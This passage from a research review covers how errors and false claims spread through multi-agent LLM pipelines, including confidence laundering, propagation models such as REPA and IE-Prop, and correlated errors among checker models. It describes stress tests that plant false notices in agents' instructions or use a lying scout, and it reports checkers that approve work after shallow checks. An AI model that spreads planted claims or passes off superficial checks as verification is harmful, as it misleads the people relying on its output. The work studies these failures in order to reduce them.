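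Long work seems to make this worse. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) judged 54 per cent of 480 agent replies to users unusable, mostly because the agent referred to material the user had never seen or used labels it had made up along the way. The share was 70 per cent after three or more rounds of tool use. A general notice about the reader didn't help, but a list of what the reply had to contain cut failures from 52 to 43 per cent. A receiving agent might manage better than a person if it can open the sender's files.

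Agents can also send accurate information that is useless. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whatever it has seen. Exchanging those estimates leaves them no wiser, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. The information lost is

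$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid P) - H(Y \mid U)$$

Here $Y$ is whether the connectors match, $P$ is the agents' estimates, $U$ is their underlying evidence, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. In this example the estimates leave one bit of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is one bit. In a more complicated version of the task, combining the estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the specifications gave all 60.

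The same researchers tested whether asking helps. One agent knew an error code, and another held a manual of 16 or 64 entries but could send only 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to write without knowing the code, the pair answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, they answered all 100 correctly. Compressing the whole manual into a compact form worked equally well at these sizes, so asking matters most when the sender cannot fit everything into its message.

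Agents often guess instead of asking for clarification. MAST's annotators recorded failures to ask, and *AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents asked few questions when their instructions left limits unclear. The surrounding software also affects how often agents ask. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the model Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own programming tool and 10.5 per cent in another, OpenCode.

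Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, had a sighted leader guide a nearly blind follower through simulated rooms. The leader saw the target in 35 per cent of episodes but the pair reached it in only 17 per cent, a gap the researchers blame on poor communication. However, a lone agent with full sight reached the target in only 16 per cent, so weak navigation may explain much of the gap. Followers asked twice as many questions in successful episodes, which suggests but doesn't prove that the questions caused the success.

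### When nobody knows what to ask

Agents find it hardest to ask questions when none of them realises that the others know something different. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which all members of a group receive the same facts favouring the wrong option, and each also receives a private fact. The group can identify the right option only by combining the private facts. Human groups also do badly at this. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) gives two reasons. Shared facts come up more often in discussion, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

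In August 2026 Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups on the other models chose correctly 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts scored near 100. These groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance, as one would expect if the misleading shared facts decided the vote.

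An earlier study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups got 30.1 per cent right, against 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them into the discussion.

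### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic's other experiment tests whether an agent can recognise a bad source. A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap, and one scout lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

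More scepticism would help in the scouting example but hurt in the hidden-profile task. Suppose a listener gives a weight $w$, between 0 and 1, to any claim that only one other agent makes. Suppose also that the hidden-profile group's shared facts favour the wrong option by 3 points, and that each of its four private facts favours the right one by 1. The listener trusts its own private fact fully, so it chooses correctly when $1 + 3w > 3$, or $w > 0.67$. Among the scouts, if the honest reports get full weight and favour the correct route by 3 points, while the lie favours the other by 5, the listener is right only when $5w < 3$, or $w < 0.6$, so no single weight works for both tasks.

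Anthropic draws the same conclusion about using a single setting for scepticism, though the conclusion depends on the numbers. If the lie were worth only 4 points, a weight of 0.7 would pass both tests. A listener can also do better than any fixed weight by discounting only sources that others have contradicted. The liar's reports contradict those of other scouts, whereas a private fact in the hidden-profile task may contradict nobody. This rule fails when a lone honest agent contradicts a mistaken majority. A listener's scepticism also does not help with facts that the agents holding them never mention.

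Li and colleagues found that the right amount of dissent varies by model even within the hidden-profile task. Instructing one of four agents to act as an adversary raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

Human institutions make trust depend on the source and the circumstances. In Anthropic's examples, markets gather dispersed private information, while the risk of a bad reputation discourages manipulation. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect the lone witness, and peer review can let a dissenting reviewer challenge an author's claims. These institutions change people's incentives and catch misplaced trust without making individuals better judges of truth. Agents generally have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

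Developers can imitate parts of this. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) taught agents to weigh their peers by past performance, much like a reputation. When the researchers made the trusted peer unreliable, accuracy fell markedly, though DeepSeek V3.2 still answered 66.7 per cent of questions correctly. Li and colleagues instead set rules for group discussion. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80 per cent, even though the agents weren't told that their information differed. However, none of these groups included an agent that lied.

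## How does one agent's error reach the final answer?

One agent's error reaches the final answer when every later agent copies it, builds on it or fails to notice it. How often this happens depends mainly on how often agents introduce errors and how often they repair the ones they inherit.

Take a chain of ten agents, each with a 5 per cent chance of spoiling work that was correct when it arrived. If no agent ever repairs a mistake, the final output is correct only when all ten get through their step without one. The chance of a wrong output is

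$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Now give each agent a 30 per cent chance of repairing wrong work that it receives. If $p$ is the probability that the work is wrong when it reaches an agent, the probability that it is wrong when it leaves is

$$p' = p(1 - 0.3) + (1 - p)\,0.05$$

The first agent starts from a correct task, so $p$ rises from 0 to 5 per cent after its step. It reaches 8.3 per cent after the second agent, 10.4 after the third and 14.1 after the tenth. More agents would hardly change this, because $p$ levels off at $0.05/(0.05+0.3)$, or 14.3 per cent, where repairs balance new mistakes. A chain of 100 agents would therefore fail about as often as a chain of ten, whereas without repair it would almost always fail.

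These figures assume that the agents' mistakes are independent, but agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. If all ten agents fail only on the same 5 per cent of tasks, then only 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, which is fewer than independent mistakes would produce. However, no agent can repair those outputs, and a checker with the same weakness will approve them.

The calculation also assumes that every later agent is equally likely to repair a given mistake. If only the next agent can repair it, because later agents can no longer see it, the share of wrong outputs rises from 14 to 31 per cent at the same 30 per cent repair rate.

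An early mistake can also determine which later agents have a chance to repair it. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that uncertainty in documents such as PDFs and spreadsheets can change how a system divides a task and which agents get the work.

### How a guess turns into a fact

A cascading hallucination is a false statement that seems more credible as it passes from agent to agent. Suppose that Ardley's filing is a poor scan and the searcher can't tell whether revenue is 428 or 482. It picks 428 and writes "revenue: $428 million", because its notes have no place to record uncertainty. The analyst, the writer and the checker then accept the figure, as they did in the second Ardley run. If another agent later asks whether Ardley is in decline, it can cite all three, although they all rely on the searcher's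 guess.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call the first step an uncertain decision handoff, in which an agent makes a decision while unsure and passes on only the decision. The result is confidence laundering, in which later agents trust the decision more than the evidence warrants because it arrives in a tidy form. The searcher writes the same note whether it was nearly split between 428 and 482 or read 428 clearly, so the analyst cannot tell which happened. The analyst may still question the number for other reasons.

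Attaching a confidence score would help only partly. A score of 60 per cent gives the analyst reason to be careful, but it needs a note such as "428 or 482, the scan is unclear" to know what to look up. In Shi and colleagues' tests, giving later agents a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty reduced overconfidence on every model they evaluated. They also propose sending part of the first model's internal state along with the text. The internal state would be hard to use where the agents run on different companies' models, and people could not read it.

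*Lost in Communication* measured how much of a subagent's uncertainty remains when an orchestrator relays its reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open-weight models. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. An orchestrator's confidence in its answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the subagent was guessing.

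Statements can come to sound more or less certain as agents repeat them. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed texts along chains of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to share the important parts with the next. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. A wild guess therefore comes to sound more credible and a well-supported finding less so, until a reader can't tell them apart by their wording.

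They also tracked 26 details in a short news article about library renovations. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared early. Without the attribution, a later agent cannot trace a claim to its source. These agents only relayed text, though, and an agent that had to calculate something from the article might keep more of its figures.

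### Errors that change form

The searcher's mistake also changed from a figure to a story as it passed through the Ardley pipeline. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested whether such changes make an error harder to detect. In their main example, an agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent, and the writer adds a cause, supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no source documents, then praises the reasoning.

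They built a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents on GPT-4o mini and gave it 140 questions about companies' filings. After the researcher finished, they altered 346 of its figures, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then looked for the errors in each agent's output with two detectors, GPT-4o, which judged what looked suspicious without access to the filings, and a program that compared numbers with the correct ones.

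| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop comes at the analyst, where a detector would have to work backwards from the growth rates and ratios to check them. The reviewer makes little difference because it only edits. Detection also depends on the type of error. Five models searching the researcher's output for errors found 71 to 98 per cent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of the altered dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be wrong by 13 per cent and still look normal.

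Part of the drop probably occurred simply because some wrong figures were no longer there to find. In a second pipeline, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks, 92 per cent of the altered figures appeared in the analyst's output, 66 per cent in the writer's and 61 per cent in the final report. Later agents had left out or corrected the rest. The writer had only 300 to 500 words, so omission probably accounts for much of the loss.

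Singh and Pawar then ran the number-matching program at every handoff and had it pass corrections to the next agent. This cut the share of errors in the final report to 16.2 per cent. When they ran it only at the end, the share was 58.4 per cent, but that version could not send a report back, so it had little chance to help. Ardley's first run shows that a late check can work if it can return the draft.

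The results also cast doubt on the assumption that the checks miss errors independently. The first check flagged 75.4 per cent of the errors, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9 per cent, so an error that escaped the first check nearly always escaped the others too. The later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already found and the next agent had failed to correct.

Singh and Pawar nevertheless multiply the shares of errors that the three checks missed (24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent) to predict that 10.6 per cent of errors survive, well below the measured 16.2 per cent. The 89.3 per cent figure also makes errors in prose look harder to catch than they are, because it is a share of all altered figures, and only 24.6 per cent of those were still in the writer's text when the third check ran. That check caught 10.7 per cent of the original errors, which is over 40 per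 cent of those that remained.

### When errors fade

Errors can also become rarer along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 two-agent and 250 three-agent chains on general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support from the evidence. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

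They also matched claims between one answer and the next to see what happened at each handoff.

| What happened to a claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| A false claim stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| A false claim became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| A false claim became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled a true claim by "correcting" it | 3.8% |
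| The claim changed meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

The correction rate of 35 per cent is close to the 30 per cent in the ten-agent example. However, part of the improvement came from deleting doubtful claims, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent scored 0.792, so the extra agents did not make the answers more accurate.

The order of the models also explains some of the fall in scores. Llama 3 70B's answers averaged 0.272413, exactly the third agent's average, so Llama evidently always came third in the chain. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.3 always came first. GPT-5.3 had the highest scores of the three models and Llama the lowest, so scores would have fallen along the chain even if no agent had corrected another.

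Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. The final score was about 0.33 with GPT-5.3 last and about 0.42 with it first. A later position therefore seems to help, but by about 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the headline result.

Errors faded in these chains but became harder to find in Singh and Pawar's, probably because the later agents in the two studies had different information. An agent that learned about photosynthesis in training can correct a mistake about it without any documents. An analyst that sees only a researcher's notes can't check what Boeing spent in this way. If so, how useful a later agent is depends on whether it can check claims against its training, the source documents or a tool. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it.

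### When errors spread

In many systems messages also travel sideways and backwards. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of one false claim in much the same way that epidemiologists model a disease. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

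The product covers every agent $j$ that sends messages to $i$. The spread rate $\beta$ is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim makes the receiver adopt it. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers new adoptions. An agent that hears the claim from three others gets three separate chances to adopt it, even if all three are repeating the same source.

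While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. The matrix $A$ records which agents send messages to which, and $\rho(A)$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the connections reinforce one another. In a full mesh of $n$ agents, $\rho(A) = n-1$.

To measure these rates, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then tracked its spread in six frameworks. In five of them, every agent adopted the notice's claim. The table shows the fitted rates for each arrangement and the share of agents that held the claim at the end.

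| Arrangement | Spread rate $\beta$ | Recovery rate $\delta$ | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A single message is least persuasive in the mesh, but the claim still reaches nearly every agent because each one receives it from several others. In a mesh of four agents with this spread rate, $\beta\rho(A)$ is $0.37 \times 3 = 1.11$. A recovery rate cannot exceed 1, so the number of agents holding the claim would grow at first however well they recover.

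The growth condition is less useful for chains because it identifies loops in which agents reinforce one another, and a chain has none. If messages only travel forwards, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth. A false claim can still pass through every agent in turn, as it does in the Ardley report, and make the final answer wrong.

In a hub, a false claim spreads much further when it starts in the central agent. When Xie and colleagues planted one there, it spread to the whole system in both frameworks they tested. When they planted it in a worker, it reached 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. A worker's false claim can spread further only if the orchestrator accepts it.

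The near-zero recovery rates should not be taken as typical of ordinary errors, because the notice was plausible and sat in an agent's instructions, which models learn to trust. The other agents may have had no way to check it. Xie and colleagues also report that 1.0 round of contaminated work came before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. That number rises almost by definition, so it shows how much work a late correction has to revise but not whether agents resist the correction.

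Agents in a debate have more opportunity to object. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some agents in a group of three, and the group then discussed a question for several rounds. None of the agents intended to deceive. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote of three separate answers without discussion, with the same number based on the false passage.

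With one misled agent, discussion was never significantly better than a plain vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. In a vote, the other agents outnumbered the misled one, but discussion gave it a chance to persuade them. With two or three misled agents, discussion raised accuracy by as much as 24 points, although not for every model and task. Discussion can correct a wrong majority because it lets agents change their minds before they answer.

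The false answers spread because misled agents disagreed with their peers far more often, not because they were unusually persuasive. A misled agent disagreed with 50 to 93 per cent of its peers, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for the others, so the group had many more chances to adopt its answer. Agents that had not read the misleading passage switched answers no more often after disagreeing with a misled agent than after disagreeing with each other. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting. These debates used passages that two AI judges had confirmed to be misleading, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less damage.

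### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

Developers want to predict how errors will travel through a pipeline without testing every possible failure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which measures how each agent responds to errors and calculates the effect on the whole system. Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold amplification, by contrast, compare whole arrangements of agents with a single agent.

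The researchers run each question twice with the same model, settings and workflow, but plant an error in the second run. A judge model then compares each agent's input and output across the two runs. It scores how much each one changed, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations, departures from the sources and irrelevance to the task.

REPA separates what reaches an agent from what the agent does with it. For agent $v$,

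$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v + \epsilon_v^{\text{in}}, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}} + \epsilon_v^{\text{out}}$$

The list $f_v$ contains the planted error, if the agent sees it directly, and the changes in the outputs of all the agents that send it messages. The input matrix $A_v$ gives how much each of these contributes to the change in the agent's input, $x_v^{\text{in}}$. The response matrix $M_v$ gives the resulting change in its output, $x_v^{\text{out}}$. $M_v$ can also represent one kind of error turning into another, such as a factual mistake in the input causing a hallucination in the output. The $\epsilon$ terms are the parts of these changes that the matrices don't account for.

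Yu and colleagues estimate the matrices by regression on one set of questions, without allowing negative entries, and then predict the results on another set. They measure the planted error where it enters, calculate the first agent's change, feed that into the next agent's equation, and continue to the end. In a single formula, the predicted change in the final answer is

$$\hat{y} = C\,(I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L)\,M B\, z$$

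Here $z$ is the planted error, $B$ places it in the agents' inputs, and $M$ contains all the response matrices. $W$ carries a change from one agent's output to the next agent's, so $W^2$ covers routes with two handoffs. $L$ is the number of handoffs on the longest route, and $C$ picks out the final answer. An agent that acts twice counts as two agents, which turns any loop into a longer chain.

The Ardley pipeline gives a simple example. The numbers are invented, and there is only one kind of error, so each matrix is a single number. A planted error changes the filing that the searcher reads by 0.5. The searcher's response is 0.8, so its notes change by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The analyst reads only the notes, and its response is 1.2 because a wrong revenue figure also produces a wrong growth rate. Its table changes by $1.2 \times 0.4 = 0.48$.

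The writer reads both the table and the notes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so its input changes by $0.7 \times 0.48 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.456$. The writer's response is 0.5, so the draft changes by 0.228, which is 45.6 per cent of the original change. Of this, 33.6 percentage points came through the analyst ($0.8 \times 1.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5$) and 12 came directly from the notes ($0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5$).

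This kind of calculation can show where an improvement would help most. Halving the analyst's response would cut the pipeline's total from 45.6 to 28.8 per cent, while halving the writer's would cut it to 22.8. Improving the writer helps more because both routes pass through it, even though the writer already dampens errors and the analyst amplifies them.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models and six workflows: a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh. An error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only 2 to 4. When every agent receives the same error, none has a correct version to compare it with.

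They then ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final answer changed. REPA's predicted order had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct regression from the planted error to the final answer, which ignored the steps in between, had a correlation of 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. These errors are large on a scale from 0 to 1, so REPA is better suited to comparing designs than to forecasting how much damage an error will do.

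Its scores also measure how much the content changed, not the probability that a task will fail. The final answer can stay correct after a large change or become wrong after a one-digit change. The answer from the run without the planted error may also have been wrong. The judge that scored these changes received information about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it as evidence, which may have made its scores more consistent than a blind judge's.

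REPA is also limited by its linear equations, in which doubling the planted error doubles the predicted effect. Singh and Pawar's results suggest that this will sometimes be wrong, because a later agent can reject a large error as implausible but accept a smaller one.

REPA can still help developers decide where to intervene. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents' instructions, then used each method to choose one agent to restore. Restoring the agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy from 17 to 31 per cent, close to the intact system's 32 per cent and better than restoring a random agent.

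In another test, the researchers gave retrieved documents only to the agent REPA selected. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16 per cent more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to REPA's choice. It was 2 points more accurate on one model, 4 points less accurate on another, and more clearly ahead on the third. The test shows that retrieval helps, but not how much REPA's choice of agent contributed, because the researchers did not try giving the documents to one agent at random.

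### Estimating the risk in one run

REPA predicts how a pipeline will react on average, but the client who received the Ardley report wants to know whether this particular run went wrong. Two methods estimate the risk of error in a single run, agent by agent. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) combines each agent's own uncertainty with the risk it inherits from earlier agents while the system is running. Higher risk in a sender never lowers the receiver's estimated risk.

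Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that this leaves out an important case. If the writer rejects the analyst's figure, that is reassuring when the analyst was wrong and worrying when the analyst was right. Their method, IE-Prop, learns a separate effect for each possibility. It estimates the risk that agent $v$ is wrong as

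$$\hat{r}_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_{p}\bigl[(1-\hat{r}_p)\,g_{pv} + \hat{r}_p\, h_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The score $b_v$ reflects the agent's own uncertainty, and $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities. For each sender $p$, $g_{pv}$ is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right and $h_{pv}$ is its effect if the sender was wrong. Whether the sender was right is unknown, so IE-Prop weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk, $\hat{r}_p$.

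Suppose the writer has a score of −1, which alone gives it a 27 per cent risk of error, and it rejects the analyst's figure. Suppose also that this rejection adds 1.5 to the score if the analyst was right and subtracts 1 if the analyst was wrong. If the analyst had a 20 per cent risk of error, the writer's score becomes $-1 + 0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0$, a risk of 50 per cent. If the analyst's risk was 80 per cent, the writer's score becomes −1.5 and its risk falls to 18 per cent.

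Ganguly and colleagues tested this on four-agent systems arranged as a chain, a mesh or a hierarchy, using small Qwen3 models. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong final answer gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one, where random guessing scores 0.5. IE-Prop's AUROC was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a version that looked only at the receiver's own text. In chains, carrying the risk forward over several steps raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

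These gains are modest, and the estimates are still unreliable in some cases. On medical questions with the smallest model, IE-Prop scored between 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing. *PropUQ-MAS* did better in some settings, including several chains on the largest model.

IE-Prop was more informative about errors that did not come from upstream. Ganguly and colleagues tested whether it could identify receivers' wrong answers to medical questions that the sender in a chain had answered correctly. It scored 0.68 on the smallest model and 0.88 on the largest. Because IE-Prop needs the receiver's finished output as well as the message, it can be used to warn the client about a doubtful report, but not to stop an agent from relying on a bad message.

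## Why do checking steps miss errors?

Checks miss errors when no agent carries them out, when they test the wrong thing, or when the checker gets the answer wrong. Adding checkers helps with this last problem only if they make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

### Skipped, shallow and wrong checks

In one AG2 run, the agents had to work out a forgotten quiz score from eight known scores and an average of 70. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, though no other score was above 100. The agents skipped the check of averaging all nine scores, which would have given 78 instead of 70 and exposed the mistake.

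ChatDev's agents checked the chess program they wrote, but the check was shallow. The program passed review because it compiled, although it broke the rules of chess and was unusable. Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers do only superficial checks, such as confirming that the code compiles or looking for leftover "TODO" comments, even when their instructions ask for a thorough review. MetaGPT's agents went further with their own chess program and wrote tests, such as whether a knight can move from b1 to c3. But they didn't test whether the program refuses illegal moves by pieces other than pawns, so a program that let a knight move anywhere would have passed. The check against the analyst's table in the second Ardley run was also shallow.

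A checker can also review the work step by step and still reach the wrong verdict. In another trace, two agents worked on a problem about a painter who has finished 5 of 12 rooms and needs 7 hours per room. One answered that 14 hours of work remained, and the other correctly answered 49. When the first agent reviewed the second's solution, it claimed to find a mistake in the subtraction, but its correction also came to 49. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and then gave 14 as its final answer.

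MAST has one failure mode for skipped or shallow checks and another for incorrect checks, but annotators can't always tell the two modes apart. For example, they labelled ChatDev's chess review as incomplete verification and MetaGPT's fairly similar tests as incorrect verification.

The remedy depends on how the check fails. If agents skip a check, ordinary code can run it every time. If a check is shallow, a developer can specify what the checker must compare the work with, such as the rules of chess or Ardley's filing. A check against the task's overall objective raised ChatDev's success rate. A checker that reaches wrong verdicts is harder to fix, and the obvious remedy is to add more checkers.

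### Three checkers with one blind spot

Suppose that three checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors, and an error gets through only if all three miss it. If they miss errors independently, only $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent, get through. If they always miss the same ones, 20 per cent get through, and two of the checkers are useless. Now suppose that the three share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The share of errors that gets through is

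$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

or 10.4 per cent, which is 13 times the figure for independent checkers. Adding more checkers of this kind would hardly help, because even ten of them would let 10 per cent through.

Errors that several agents tend to make together are correlated errors. The usual measure is the correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. It is 0.5 when checkers share a judgement half the time. If $n$ checkers have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their verdicts contain about as much information as those of

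$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent checkers. Three checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5 independent ones.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, if three checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, all three could miss the same error between 4 and 12 per cent of the time, depending on how often the third misses the errors that the other two both miss.

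### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A developer who picks the best available model for each role may therefore get agents that share more of their mistakes.

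More recent measurements support this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better, much as a checker might choose between two drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table gives results for several panels on the same 400 pairs.

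| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five small models to the six strong ones doubled the amount of independent information ($n_{\text{eff}}$), because the two groups made different mistakes. But a vote among all eleven was less accurate than a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models also made many more mistakes. On a second dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the panel of eleven did best. So a diverse panel helps when its members are of similar quality, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ does not reliably predict accuracy.

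A majority vote can do worse than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions and reports that a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but a majority vote still fails when most of the others agree on a wrong one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

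On some questions no model has the right answer. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2 per cent. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, could not score above 94.8 per cent on this set. With only 17 such problems the estimate is rough, but the gap is large enough that a developer should measure shared failures directly instead of estimating them from pairwise correlations.

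Models also share mistakes in numerical work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models when they estimated quantities. At that correlation, 30 estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

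Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the tests, because models that all give the same "wrong" answer may be right. But an audit of the answers used to score the small models' estimates flagged only 5.5 per cent of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5 per cent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six questions on which four models unanimously gave an answer that was marked wrong. Four of the six proved to be genuine shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the correct answer was per gram. The third Ardley run went wrong over a similar convention, and another model that assumed the same convention would have approved the draft.

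### When the checker runs on the same model

Agents that run on the same model are even more alike. In the estimation study, repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.91. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a game together, 18 of 30 agents in an early version gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half of the agents built ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images) or compilers. The agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another.

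None of these choices is an error, but if the most natural choice had been a bad one, most of the group would have made it. The agents also had unusually similar starting points. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

A checker that runs on the same model as the author is likely to accept the author's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when the researchers hid who wrote each answer and adjusted for each checker's overall leniency.

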